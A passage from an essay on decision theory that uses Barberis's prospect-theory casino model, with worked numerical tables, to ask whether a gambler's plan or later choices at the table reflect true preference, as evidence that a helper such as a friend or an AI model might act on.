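# Whether a Gambler's Plan or Later Choice Shows What the Gambler Truly Prefers

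## How a gambler's plan and later choices come apart

A gambler enters a casino planning to keep playing if the first bets win and to go home if they lose. The first bet loses, and now the gambler wants to stay. The game hasn't changed, and the gambler knew the odds beforehand, including that an early loss was as likely as an early win. Economists call preferences like these time-inconsistent when a person prefers one action for a future situation but another once in it, without learning anything new about the odds or payoffs.

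Suppose someone wants to help a gambler get what the gambler truly prefers. The helper might be a friend holding the car keys, a regulator who could make casinos offer loss limits, or an AI system acting on the gambler's behalf. The helper has two conflicting pieces of evidence. The plan, which economists also call the ex ante plan, is what the gambler, before the first bet, prefers to do at each point that play might reach. The in-the-moment choice is what the gambler chooses on reaching such a point. The helper has to decide which of them should count as the gambler's preference.

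Developers of AI assistants already face a version of this problem, because an assistant can learn what people want from what they say or from what they do. In the experiment behind *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), one AI agent received 13 choices that a person had made between risky options, and another received a prompt with the same person's instructions for choosing. The first correctly predicted 74% of people's later choices, and the second 71%. But even a certain prediction that the gambler will stay at the table wouldn't settle whether an assistant should help with that. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which discusses shifting moral judgements, makes the answer depend on why a person's preferences differ over time, so the first question is why the gambler's do.

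"True preference" can mean the parameters that generate the behaviour, a few numbers from which a modeller could predict both the plan and the choices at the table, or it can mean the judgement that a helper should act on. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) draw nearly the same distinction in *How are Preferences Revealed?* Their "revealed preferences" are tastes that would make sense of a person's observed actions, and their "normative preferences" represent the person's actual interests. One way they describe to get from revealed to normative preferences is to estimate the parameters of a behavioural model that includes mistakes, then apply a set of normative axioms. These axioms are assumptions about which parts of the fitted behaviour deserve respect, and they can't be derived from the data.

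Beshears and colleagues illustrate time inconsistency with a task that takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 units one period later. The person counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. When planning ahead, the person counts the effort as 2 and the benefit as 3, and so plans to do the task. When the day comes, the effort counts as the full 4 and the benefit still counts as 3, so the person puts it off. Beshears and colleagues conclude that such a person has "two competing sets of revealed preferences" and that choosing between them takes a further normative assumption. As an illustration, they offer the assumption that we should disregard the person's impatience but respect their attitudes to risk. That might work for someone who keeps putting off saving, but it doesn't help with the gambler, whose attitudes to risk produce the conflict.

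### Cumulative prospect theory

In standard economic theory, a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each possible level of wealth by its probability and adding the results. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed cumulative prospect theory, a different account of how people actually choose. In this theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and give each one a decision weight in place of its probability.

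The value function turns an amount of money x into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so the second 10 dollars won adds less value than the first, and the second 10 dollars lost hurts less than the first. This makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. The number λ, which is greater than 1, measures loss aversion. If λ is 2, losing 10 dollars is twice as bad as winning 10 dollars is good.

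The weighting function turns a probability P into a weight:

w(P) = P^δ / (P^δ + (1 − P)^δ)^(1/δ).

When δ equals 1, the weight equals the probability. As δ falls below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and medium ones get too little, and the curve becomes fairly flat between them.

People apply this function to ranks of outcomes, hence the word "cumulative". The decision weight on a gain is w of the chance of getting that gain or anything better, minus w of the chance of getting something strictly better. For a loss, "worse" replaces "better". The value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value times its decision weight. If a gamble has only one possible gain, the weight on that gain is w of its probability, and the same holds for a single possible loss.

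Someone who overpays for a lottery ticket may know the exact odds and like long shots anyway, because decision weights are distinct from beliefs about the odds. If this theory describes the gambler correctly, a helper can't fix the gambler's problem by explaining the odds.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students. The medians were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ, with weighting parameters of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

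### A casino with two bets

In *A Model of Casino Gambling*, the economist Nicholas Barberis (2009) works out what a person with these attitudes would do in a casino that offers the same even-odds bet repeatedly, up to some last round. The gambler can leave at any point, and each choice between betting again and leaving is a continuation decision. The gambler judges everything by total winnings or losses on leaving, so the reference point stays at the wealth the gambler walked in with. Barberis defends this assumption by noting that when we ask a friend back from a casino how much they won, we mean over the whole visit.

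An example with two rounds is small enough to check by hand. Suppose each bet wins or loses 10 dollars with equal chances, and α = 0.95, δ = 0.4 and λ = 1.5. Then the values are 8.91 for winning 10 dollars, 17.22 for winning 20, −13.37 for losing 10 and −25.83 for losing 20. The two relevant weights are w(1/4) ≈ 0.221 and w(1/2) ≈ 0.268. Before the first bet, the gambler can choose among five plans.

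| Plan | Dollars won or lost on leaving, with chances | Value before play |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 for certain | 0 |
| Loss-exit: leave after a loss, bet again after a win | −10 (1/2), 0 (1/4), +20 (1/4) | +0.22 |
| One bet only | −10 (1/2), +10 (1/2) | −1.19 |
| Always bet twice | −20 (1/4), 0 (1/2), +20 (1/4) | −1.90 |
| Gain-exit: leave after a win, bet again after a loss | −20 (1/4), 0 (1/4), +10 (1/2) | −3.32 |

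For the loss-exit plan, the chance of winning 20 dollars adds 0.221 × 17.22, or 3.80, and the chance of losing 10 dollars subtracts 0.268 × 13.37, or 3.58. The total is only +0.22, about the value of gaining 20 cents, but every other way of playing has a negative value, so the gambler starts with this plan.

If the first bet wins, leaving has a value of 8.91, since the 10 dollars are certain. Betting again gives an even chance of 20 dollars or nothing, which has a value of 0.268 × 17.22, or 4.61, so the gambler leaves, contrary to plan. If the first bet loses, leaving has a value of −13.37. Betting again gives an even chance of losing 20 dollars or getting back to zero, which has a value of −0.268 × 25.83, or −6.92, so the gambler stays, again contrary to plan. Neither choice is close in money terms. After a win, betting again is as good as a sure gain of 5 dollars, while leaving keeps 10.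 After a loss, betting again is as bad as a sure loss of 5 dollars, while leaving means losing 10.

A gambler who enters with a plan valued at +0.22 but then makes these choices at the table ends up following the gain-exit plan. Before play, the gambler valued that plan at −3.32, the lowest of the five and about as bad as a sure loss of $2.30.

Loss-exit and gain-exit both have expected winnings of zero and last one and a half bets on average, and their possible results are mirror images. Loss-exit gives a likely small loss and an unlikely larger win, while gain-exit gives a likely small win and an unlikely larger loss. The gambler's preferences at the door and at the table therefore differ only over the shape of the risk.

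After a loss, the gambler keeps playing because the reference point stays fixed. Leaving means accepting a loss for the evening, while betting again offers a chance to wipe it out. If the gambler instead wrote off the first loss and started counting again from the money left, the second bet would have the same value as in the "one bet only" row, −1.19 against 0 for leaving, and the gambler would go home as planned.

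### Why the weights shift

The probabilities changed between the door and the table, as they must once some of the uncertainty is resolved. The gambler's tastes, described by α, δ, λ and the weighting function, stayed the same.

On the winning side, before play, betting again after a win offers a 1/4 chance of 20 dollars, and stopping after a win offers a 1/2 chance of 10 dollars. These contribute 3.80 and 2.39 to the value of a plan, so betting again looks better. After the first bet wins, both chances double, so the 20 dollars have a 1/2 chance and the 10 dollars are certain. If the gambler weighted outcomes by their probabilities, as in expected utility theory, both contributions would double as well, and the ranking couldn't change. But the gambler's weight on the 20 dollars rises only about a fifth, from 0.221 to 0.268, while the weight on the 10 dollars nearly quadruples, from 0.268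 to 1. The gambler therefore now prefers the certain 10 dollars to the gamble that looked better before play.

The same reasoning applies to losses, with the signs reversed. At the door, leaving after a loss is valued at −3.58 and betting on at −5.70, so the gambler plans to leave. Once the gambler has lost 10 dollars, that loss is certain and gets full weight, while the possible 20-dollar loss has an even chance and gets a weight of only 0.268, so the gambler bets on.

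In the two-bet casino, the reversal comes from the flat middle of the weighting function together with its large jump at certainty. The extra weight on long shots, which prospect theory famously uses to explain their appeal, plays no part, since a chance of 1/4 gets a weight of 0.221, slightly less than its probability. It does matter when there are more rounds. Barberis's main example has five rounds and a gambler with α = 0.95, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5. At the door, the chance of winning all five bets and leaving with 50 dollars is 1/32, or about 0.031, but it gets a weight of about 0.131, more than four times as much. The gambler therefore plans to keep betting after four wins. But after four wins, the chance of getting the 50 dollars is 1/2, which gets a weight of only 0.354. Leaving with 40 dollars then has a value of 33.3 and betting again a value of 30.9, so the gambler leaves. After four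 losses in a row, leaving has a value of −49.9 and betting again a value of −46.3, so the gambler keeps betting.

If "true preference" means the gambler's parameters, the gambler has exactly one, and it is the same at the door and at the table. A helper who knew all three parameters perfectly could predict everything the gambler would plan and do. But the helper would still have two opposite rankings of the same action and couldn't choose between them using the parameters alone.

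### Three gamblers with the same preferences

How such a gambler behaves depends on whether they foresee wanting to abandon the plan and whether they have a way to stick to it. Barberis distinguishes three cases, following a division the economist Robert Strotz made in 1955.

The naive gambler doesn't realise that the later choices will depart from the plan, and so enters the two-bet casino for +0.22 but ends up on the path with a value of −3.32. Barberis points out that naivety can take two forms. Some people don't foresee the temptation, and they may learn to after enough visits. Others foresee it but wrongly believe they'll resist, and they can go on believing this despite a lot of contrary experience.

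The sophisticated gambler without commitment can predict their later choices but can't bind themselves to a plan. Reasoning backwards from the last bet, this gambler expects to stop after a win and continue after a loss, so entering the casino amounts to choosing gain-exit. Gain-exit has a value of −3.32 and staying out has a value of 0, so the gambler stays home. The loss-exit plan is still the most attractive of the five, but it isn't really available to this gambler, who wouldn't follow it once inside.

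A sophisticated gambler who can commit to the plan enters and gets the +0.22. The usual device is to bring a small amount of cash and leave the bank card at home, so that there is nothing left to bet after a loss. It's harder to find a device that keeps people betting after a win. Barberis suggests that casinos may supply one when they give free meals and rooms to customers who are ahead, since they are the most tempted to leave early. By committing before entering, the gambler overrules the wishes of later selves, where a "self" means the person choosing at one moment. Barberis remarks that the later selves may be making an error by ignoring risks they have already run.

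These three people have the same attitude to risk, but one enters the casino and chases losses, one never enters, and one enters and leaves after a loss.

The naive gambler's evening is worth −3.32 when judged by the gambler's preferences before the gambling starts. After losing 10 dollars, the gambler values betting again at −6.92 and stopping at −13.37, and after a win, the gambler values stopping at 8.91 and betting again at 4.61. Each choice was therefore the better one by the standard the gambler held when making it. Saying that the naive gambler did badly assumes that the plan is the right standard, and that assumption needs an argument.

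### How general the reversal is

The two-bet example is easy to check, but it needs fairly specific numbers. Barberis shows that with two rounds a gambler enters with a loss-exit plan only if 2^α × w(1/4) / w(1/2) is greater than λ. In the example the left side is 1.59 and λ is 1.5, so the gambler enters, but only by a small margin. If δ were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the left side would be 1.46 and the gambler would stay out. Two rounds leave little room to build up the small chance of a big win that makes a casino attractive to someone who hates losses.

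The example's gambler is unusual compared with the people in most experiments. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers. Its average for the curvature of the value function corresponds to an α of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, well below the example's 0.95. Its average sensitivity to probability was 0.68, on a scale where 1 means no distortion of this kind, so the example's weighting is stronger than usual. For loss aversion, Brown, Imai and colleagues examined 607 estimates and found a mean of 1.955, against 1.5 in the example. All three differences make a loss-exit plan more appealing. However, estimates vary a great deal between studies, and even after accounting for how each study was done, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues could explain only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity to probability.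 The strength of the weighting also affects the size of the conflict. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) shows that a measure of the gap between naive and sophisticated stopping grows as the weighting gets stronger.

More rounds make the pattern much less fragile. Barberis used a computer to solve the five-round casino for 8,000 parameter combinations, with 20 evenly spaced values each for α (0 to 1), δ (0.3 to 1) and λ (1 to 4). With five rounds, a plan counts as loss-exit if the gambler expects to stay longer on evenings that end in a gain than on evenings that end in a loss, and as gain-exit if the reverse is true.

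The naive gambler enters with a plan in 1,813 of the 8,000 cases. In 1,021 of those, the plan is loss-exit, and the gambler's behaviour at the table is always nearly the reverse. In the other 792, the gambler plans on gain-exit and more or less follows the plan, so a helper has little trouble reconciling plan and choice. Those 792 cases mostly require parameters far from Tversky and Kahneman's medians, such as very weak probability weighting or a value function that bends sharply. The sophisticated gambler without commitment enters in 753 cases, always to follow a gain-exit strategy. The sophisticated gambler with commitment enters in the same 1,813 cases as the naive one, with the same plans, but keeps to them.

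These are counts of points on a grid, not of people, so they don't measure what percentage of gamblers reverse their plans. They do show that the reversal doesn't depend on one particular set of numbers. In Barberis's main example, the gambler planned to stop at every point in the region of losses but in fact bets at every one, while on the winning side the plan and the choices disagree at only a few points. The gambler with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters stays out of the five-round casino, but Barberis proves that 26 rounds are enough for that gambler to enter.

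Barberis found the best plan by trying every possible one, which soon becomes impractical as the number of rounds grows. Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021), in *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, ran the same kind of search on a desktop computer. Five rounds took 39 seconds, seven took 27 hours, and they estimated that eight would take 300 days. They devised a faster method, which requires letting the gambler flip a coin to help decide whether to stop. With five rounds, the best plan under this method matches Barberis's except at two points, where the gambler now stops with a probability below 4%. The method allowed them to study casinos of up to 20 rounds. Across the parameter values they tried, the naive gamblers who entered took their gains early and never stopped while they were behind. Real people seem to behave similarly. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in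 Risky Choice*, found in both brokerage records and experiments that people planned to stop after losses but in practice stopped after gains.

These results assume fair bets, which casinos don't offer. Barberis also ran the model with odds slightly against the gambler and got similar behaviour, but with those odds, longer play loses more money on average. For most parameter values, the naive gambler stays longer on average than the one who can commit, and so loses more. In one five-round casino where each 10-dollar bet wins with probability 0.465, the plan loses 1.43 dollars on average and the naive gambler's actual play loses 2.57. A helper who considered only money would prefer the plan to the choices at the table, but would also have to prefer staying home to both, which the gambler didn't want to do when entering the casino.

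## The case for following the plan

Before the first bet, the gambler can compare loss-exit and gain-exit directly, with every possible result in view, and prefers loss-exit. Inside the casino, the gambler never makes this comparison. After losing or winning 10 dollars, the gambler compares only leaving with making one more bet, yet these choices add up to gain-exit. Supporters of the plan can argue that the comparison made before the first bet shows what the gambler wants from an evening of gambling, because it is the only one between whole evenings.

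Heimer and colleagues tested a similar comparison without having people go through a series of wins and losses. They designed two single gambles. One resembled the results that other participants' plans would have produced, with a small chance of a large win, and the other resembled the results of those participants' actual choices, with a small chance of a large loss. People could take either gamble or a sure amount of money, and they overwhelmingly took the gamble modelled on the plans. But they chose before knowing any result, just as a planner does. Someone who has already lost 10 dollars could still ask why outcomes that are no longer possible should matter.

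### Risks already run

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, answers with a story about a mother who has one treat and two children. She can't divide the treat and doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. She tosses, and her daughter wins. Her son reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, so by her own preferences she should toss again. She refuses, because he has had his chance.

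Expected utility theory rules out the mother's preference for tossing a coin, since a gamble between two equally good outcomes can't be better than both. But she doesn't seem foolish. The son relies on separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen and not on risks already run. If his mother accepted it, she would want another toss after every toss and would never hand over the treat. She can stop after one because the toss she has already made still matters to her choice. Machina claims more generally that when people with such preferences have run a risk that didn't come true, the risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but is still relevant.

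Machina calls the son's principle "consequentialism", though he doesn't mean the moral theory. The economist Peter Hammond defends the principle. Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that a gambler who gives it up still includes the results that could have happened, with their original probabilities, when calculating each later choice.

Suppose the gambler has lost the first bet. The calculation still includes the half of the possible evenings that began with a win, and the second bet the gambler planned to make on them. Leaving completes the loss-exit plan, valued at +0.22, while betting again completes the "always bet twice" plan, valued at −1.90, so the gambler leaves. If the gambler wins the first bet instead, the calculation still includes the 1/2 chance of losing 10 dollars. Betting again completes loss-exit at +0.22, while leaving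 completes "one bet only" at −1.19, so the gambler bets again.

A gambler who reasons like this follows the plan without needing to leave their bank card at home. This holds even if the gambler planned badly for the other half of the evenings, when they win. If they assume they would have left after a win, leaving after a loss has a value of −1.19 and betting again has a value of −3.32, so they still leave.

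In a footnote, Barberis draws on Machina to justify a gambler who commits to the plan and overrules his later self. On this view, the later self makes an error of "consequentialism". Barberis offers this as one interpretation, and adds that it may be interesting to study a model in which the gambler entering the casino gives his later selves' preferences at least some weight.

Machina's example doesn't establish that the later choice is an error, though. The mother's case shows that a reasonable person can let past risks count, but not that everyone must. The gambler in the two-bet casino doesn't let them count, and so prefers to bet again after a loss. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) reviews research that starts from a person's initial preferences and looks for later preferences that would keep the first plan optimal. Finding such preferences shows how a person could be consistent, but it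 doesn't show that a particular gambler has them.

The mother's toss also gave her son a fair chance. We could therefore describe the outcome as "his sister gets the treat after a fair toss" and explain the mother's refusal without claiming that past risks matter in general. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) discusses this kind of redescription, using a similar case about sharing candy between friends. It warns that if we include too much about the original gamble in the description of each outcome, the theory hardly constrains choice.

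It's less obvious how a lost bet benefited someone who cares only about money. A defender of the plan could reply that the gambler accepted a likely loss of 10 dollars in return for a 1/4 chance of winning 20, and got that chance, just as people whose lottery tickets don't win have still received what they paid for. I find this a decent reply, but it supports leaving after a loss only if the gambler still sees the evening as one purchase.

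### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice, a way of keeping to a plan that doesn't require the gambler's wishes at the table to change. A resolute person picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even at points where they would choose differently if they faced the remaining options afresh. A sophisticated person who can't commit instead adjusts the plan to fit what they expect to do later.

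Lotito illustrates the difference with a pair of preferences that Kahneman and Tversky studied. A person prefers 2,400 dollars for certain to a 33/34 chance of 2,500 dollars, but prefers a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Suppose this person could enter a draw with a 34% chance of reaching a choice between the sure 2,400 and the 33/34 chance of 2,500. Before the draw, they want to gamble on the 2,500, which gives them a 33% chance of it overall. But a sophisticated person foresees that they would take the sure 2,400 if they reached the choice, so they treat the draw as a 34% chance of 2,400. They would swap it for a 34% chance of 2,401 dollars with a consolation prize of 1 dollar. The resolute person enters the draw and gambles on the 2,500, which the sophisticated person would also have preferred at the start.

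The same thing happens in the two-bet casino, where the sophisticated gambler without commitment stays home, for a value of 0, while the resolute gambler gets +0.22. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, makes a related complaint about the standard theory of rational choice. If people can treat a rule only as a guideline and never as a real constraint on their choices, they have to settle for second best.

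One can argue that the gambler still prefers the plan after losing the first bet, even if they now want to stay. If asked at that moment to rank the five plans for an evening, they would put loss-exit first, just as they did at the door. Only the available options have changed. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* names two standards for judging the gambler's choice. "Open prospects" evaluates an action by the person's present preferences among the gambles still available, while "initial prospects" uses their present preferences among the gambles available at the start. Staying after a loss is not irrational under open prospects, and leaving is not irrational under initial prospects. The paper considers initial prospects intuitively implausible, but argues that neither standard can establish that people must have separable preferences.

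Another argument for resolve is that a gambler without it may pay to be held to a plan. Suppose a sophisticated gambler can pay 10 cents for a device that enforces the loss-exit plan. The plan still has a value of about +0.16 after 10 cents is subtracted from every result, so the gambler pays. However the evening goes, they finish it 10 cents poorer than if they had followed the same plan unaided. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* treats a sure loss of this kind as a better reason for criticism than a mere difference between plan and choice, because the person does worse whatever happens.

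This helps explain why McClennen thought resolve could make sense to the later self too. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he held that a person should be able to defend a plan both when making it and when acting on it, and that planning saves resources the person values at both times. In the casino, the resource is the 10 cents. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, similarly interprets resolute choice as cooperation between a person's successive selves, which can stop them from choosing a strategy worse than another available one.

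The gambler may also give up less by sticking to the plan than someone who resists an ordinary temptation. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of a person who plans to stream one episode of a show during a coffee break and, after watching it, prefers to watch another. This person now wants a different outcome. The gambler wants more money rather than less throughout the evening, and only their preference between gambles over money changes. If a person's ends consist only of outcomes, the gambler can leave after a loss without acting against those ends.

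The gambler could also avoid wasting 10 cents by refusing to buy the device and then betting however they like, so the sure-loss argument doesn't single out the plan. The argument doesn't apply to the naive gambler, who never sees a reason to buy the device. If only outcomes matter, neither the preference for loss-exit nor the preference for betting on has authority, since both are preferences among gambles. After losing, the gambler can also accept that resolve saved 10 cents at the door and still ask why they shouldn't bet again now that the money is safe. McClennen's answer works only if the gambler cares about being someone who carries out plans, or about future evenings when being that kind of person would help.

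### The long-run criterion

Economists who study impatience have a well-known reason for siding with the planner. In the simplest version of their model, a person values a course of action at

value now + β × (total value later),

where β is less than 1 for someone with present bias, meaning that they give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin judged such a person's behaviour by its long-run utility, which is what the formula gives when β equals 1.

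In Beshears and colleagues' example of a person who plans to do a task and then puts it off, β, the weight on future effort and benefits, is 1/2. The long-run criterion supports the plan. When the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, β halves both and doesn't change which is larger, so the planner ranks the options as an unbiased person would.

The criterion doesn't always favour people who foresee their own behaviour. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a person who halves the value of future films (β = 1/2) has a coupon for one film, and the films on the next four Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. An unbiased person would wait for the last one. The naive person plans to wait but goes on the third Saturday, because 8 is more than half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees this, and also that on the second Saturday they would take 5 over half of 8. They therefore take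 3 over half of 5 on the first Saturday and see the worst film. He and Zhou cite O'Donoghue and Rabin's work to show that sophisticated people can do worse than naive ones in the long run, and argue that no uniform criterion exists for ranking naive, committed and sophisticated behaviour.

The closest equivalent to setting β to 1 for the gambler is to remove probability weighting, so that each outcome is weighted by its actual probability. If the planner's ranking stayed the same, a helper could treat the plan as the gambler's unbiased judgement. I have recalculated the two-bet casino this way, with the value function unchanged.

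| Plan | Value with weighting | Value without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Loss-exit | +0.22 | −2.38 |
| One bet only | −1.19 | −2.23 |
| Always bet twice | −1.90 | −2.15 |
| Gain-exit | −3.32 | −2.00 |

Without weighting, the gambler stays home, and loss-exit falls from first place to last. After a loss, betting again still has a higher value than leaving (−12.91 versus −13.37), and after a win, leaving still has a higher value than betting again (8.91 versus 8.61). So the correction removes the reason for the plan but doesn't change what the gambler wants to do at the table.

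Present bias disappears when a person plans far enough ahead, but probability weighting affects the gambler's plan from the start. Heimer and colleagues note that factors with no normative weight seem to drive both planned and actual choices under risk, so they looked for further evidence by framing the same choices differently. A supporter of the plan therefore has to argue that the gambler's taste for a small chance of a larger win deserves respect, since they can't defend the plan as what the gambler would want without probability weighting.

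### Which earlier moment counts

A gambler who makes a plan at the door may already have made another at home. If the plan made at the door has authority because it came before the gambler sat down at the table, the plan made at home should have even more. This matters when the two plans conflict, as they sometimes do.

Suppose the gambler's loss aversion, λ, is 1.65 instead of 1.5, and the casino is full on half of all evenings. At home, a gambler who plans to play loss-exit if there's room has a 1/8 chance of winning 20 dollars and a 1/4 chance of losing 10. The decision weights are about 0.193 and 0.221, which give the trip a value of +0.08, so the gambler sets out. If there is room when they arrive, the chances rise to 1/4 and 1/2, the weights rise to 0.221 and 0.268, and the value of the same plan falls to −0.14. The gambler now wants to go home, although they knew all along that the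 casino might have room.

In the original example, with λ at 1.5, the value is +0.38 at home and +0.22 at the door, so the gambler goes in either way. But as the altered example shows, the gambler's preferences can change between home and the door through the same process that changes them between the door and the table. A theorem by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel favours the first moment, but a helper would still have to decide where the relevant series of choices begins.

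A supporter of the plan could answer that the helper should count all the risks that belong to the evening's gambling and no others. Whether the casino has room isn't one of the bets, so the door is the right point at which to judge the gambler's preference. This answer fits Barberis's assumption that people judge a casino visit by its total winnings. However, the door then has authority because the gambling starts there, not because it comes before the table. Someone who thinks of their gambling year by year would count different risks. Machina's argument also needs a rule for which risks to count, because if risks already taken still matter, we need a reason to include the bet from ten minutes ago and leave out last week's.

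I think it is reasonable to treat the evening as a single unit if the gambler sees it that way. A helper should check this rather than assume it, because the plan can depend on the answer.

### What following the plan means after a win

Helping a gambler follow the plan sometimes means encouraging more gambling. A friend with the car keys should insist on driving the gambler home after a loss, even though the gambler now prefers another bet. After a win, the friend should refuse to drive and get the gambler to keep playing, even though the gambler would rather take the 10 dollars home. With slightly unfair odds, betting again after a win also loses money on average, such as 70 cents on a 10-dollar bet that wins with probability 0.465, as in one of Barberis's examples.

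The gambler values the two halves of the plan as a package, not the cautious half alone, because the possible 20-dollar win makes the likely 10-dollar loss acceptable. The table shows how much the gambler values the evening on arrival if the helper can influence only some of the choices and the gambler makes the others while gambling.

| What the helper can ensure | What the gambler ends up doing | Value before play |
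|---|---|---|
| Leaving after a loss and betting again after a win | Loss-exit | +0.22 |
| Only leaving after a loss | One bet only | −1.19 |
| Only betting again after a win | Always bet twice | −1.90 |
| Neither | Gain-exit | −3.32 |

Entering with only a loss limit has a value of −1.19, which is worse than the 0 from staying out. If a loss limit is all the helper can offer, the gambler's ranking at the door supports advising them to stay home. If the gambler is already committed to the first bet, the same ranking supports the limit, because playing without it has a value of −3.32. The helper can therefore use the planner's preferences even when the planner's favourite option is unavailable.

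A supporter of this view must also accept the advice to the winner. A helper who could ensure both halves of the plan but enforces only the loss limit turns an evening worth +0.22 into one worth −1.19. The helper might do this to save the gambler money or to discourage gambling, but couldn't justify it as following the gambler's plan.

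## The case for following the choice made at the moment

A friend who drives the gambler home after the first loss overrules someone who understands the situation. The gambler is 10 dollars down and would rather bet again than leave. The loss-exit plan appealed to them at the door because it included a 1/4 chance of winning 20 dollars, but the first loss eliminated that chance whether or not they go home.

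Another person with the same preferences might drop a 10-dollar note on the way to the casino, count the loss as part of the evening's result, and arrive just in time for the last bet. This person would want to bet too. Both people have the same options and feel the same way about them, but only the first has a plan to break. It would be odd for a helper to let the second person play and make the first one leave. Machina would answer that the first person has already had a chance to win, but after the loss that person no longer cares about that chance.

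The case for the later choice depends mostly on separability, the principle that only what can still happen should matter. A weaker argument is that the gambler at the table will have to live with the result. It is weaker because the gambler who made the plan will have to live with it too. The next morning, the gambler will just wish they had lost less, which they also wanted at the door and at the table. That wish doesn't help anyone choose between a sure loss of 10 dollars and an even chance of losing 20.

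### Hammond's argument for separability

Peter Hammond's argument concerns decision trees, which are branching diagrams where a person chooses at some points and chance decides at others. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, bases it on three axioms:

1. A person has some way of behaving in almost any finite decision tree.
2. At any point of choice, the person behaves the same way whether the tree starts there or earlier.
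3. The person's behaviour depends only on the possible outcomes and their chances, so if two trees make the same gambles available, the person ends up with the same gamble in both.

The gambler in the two-bet casino can't satisfy all three axioms. For simplicity, suppose the gambler will bet again after a win, so that only the choice after a loss is open. If the gambler started an evening 10 dollars down with one bet left, the gambler would bet. By the second axiom, the gambler must also bet after losing 10 dollars in the first round.

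Now suppose that, at the door, the casino asks the gambler to write down what the dealer should do after a loss. The gambler can get the same gambles as before, so the third axiom requires the gambler to write "bet again". But the gambler would write "leave", following the loss-exit plan.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, showed that anyone who behaves as the axioms require has preferences that satisfy the independence axiom. According to this axiom, if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when you have the same chance of getting either gamble and the outcome is otherwise the same. The gambler violates independence by preferring another bet to a sure loss of 10 dollars, but preferring the loss when each option has a 1/2 chance and the other half is a win on the first bet. If someone who behaves as the axioms require also responds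 continuously to changes in probability, they must maximise expected utility.

Separability alone favours betting again after a loss. Combined with the requirement that plan and choice agree, it rules out the preferences behind them but does not settle whether the gambler should change the plan or the choice. Suppose two people value the possible results as follows and weight each value by its probability.

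| Dollars won or lost | First person's value | Second person's value |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −25 | −19 |
| −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +10 | 9 | 10 |
| +20 | 21 | 15 |

Loss-exit is the best plan for the first person, with a value of +0.25. After a loss, leaving is worth −10 to this person and betting again is worth −12.5, so they leave as planned. Gain-exit is the best plan for the second person, also with a value of +0.25. After a loss, leaving is worth −10 to this person and betting again is worth −9.5, so they bet again as planned. Both people satisfy Hammond's axioms, so a helper can't use the axioms to decide whether our gambler should leave or stay.

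Someone who wants to keep the gambler's preferences has to give up one of the axioms. McClennen's resolute gambler gives up the second by leaving after losing the first bet, even though the same gambler would bet if the evening had started 10 dollars down. A defender of the in-the-moment choice keeps the second and gives up the third, accepting that the gambler would write "leave" on the dealer's slip but bet again if free to choose later. The defender therefore can't claim Hammond's full support, and has to accept that a gambler who foresees this might pay for the slip.

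In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, a later version of his argument, Hammond (2022) concludes that preferences of the kind Machina defended, including the gambler's, are irrational. On his account, a rational person avoids results they could have predicted they would regret. Bad luck doesn't count, so losing the first bet isn't regrettable in this sense. But our gambler can't avoid predictable regret. After a loss, leaving means taking the option they now like less, and betting again completes the evening they liked least when they arrived.

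Hammond illustrates this kind of regret with an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. He then reflects that if he already owned the car, he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and realises he has made an error. Savage trusted the narrower comparison, in which only the radio is at stake. The gambler at the table also makes a narrower comparison, with only the second bet at stake. But narrowing his choice also makes the 10-dollar loss certain rather than possible, and his weighting function jumps at certainty. The narrower comparison may therefore distort the gambler's judgment, even though it corrected the car buyer's.

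Hammond contrasts his test with a proposal by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who would call a person's behaviour irrational if they would want to change it after seeing an analysis of their choices. A gambler might look through all these numbers and still not want to change. That gambler isn't irrational on Gilboa's definition, so a helper would have to ask the gambler whether they want to change and couldn't settle the question by proving a theorem.

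### Whether distance improves judgement

People often trust the plan because the gambler made it calmly, before play began. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe two opposite views about someone who chooses one thing in advance and another when the time comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because lapses of self-control are less likely when people choose in advance. Others would trust the later choice because "reward is properly appreciated only in the moment", and people intellectualise it too much from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel think the pattern of choices can't settle which view is right. Someone who always plans to skip dessert and always eats it might be weak-willed, or might forget each time how good dessert is.

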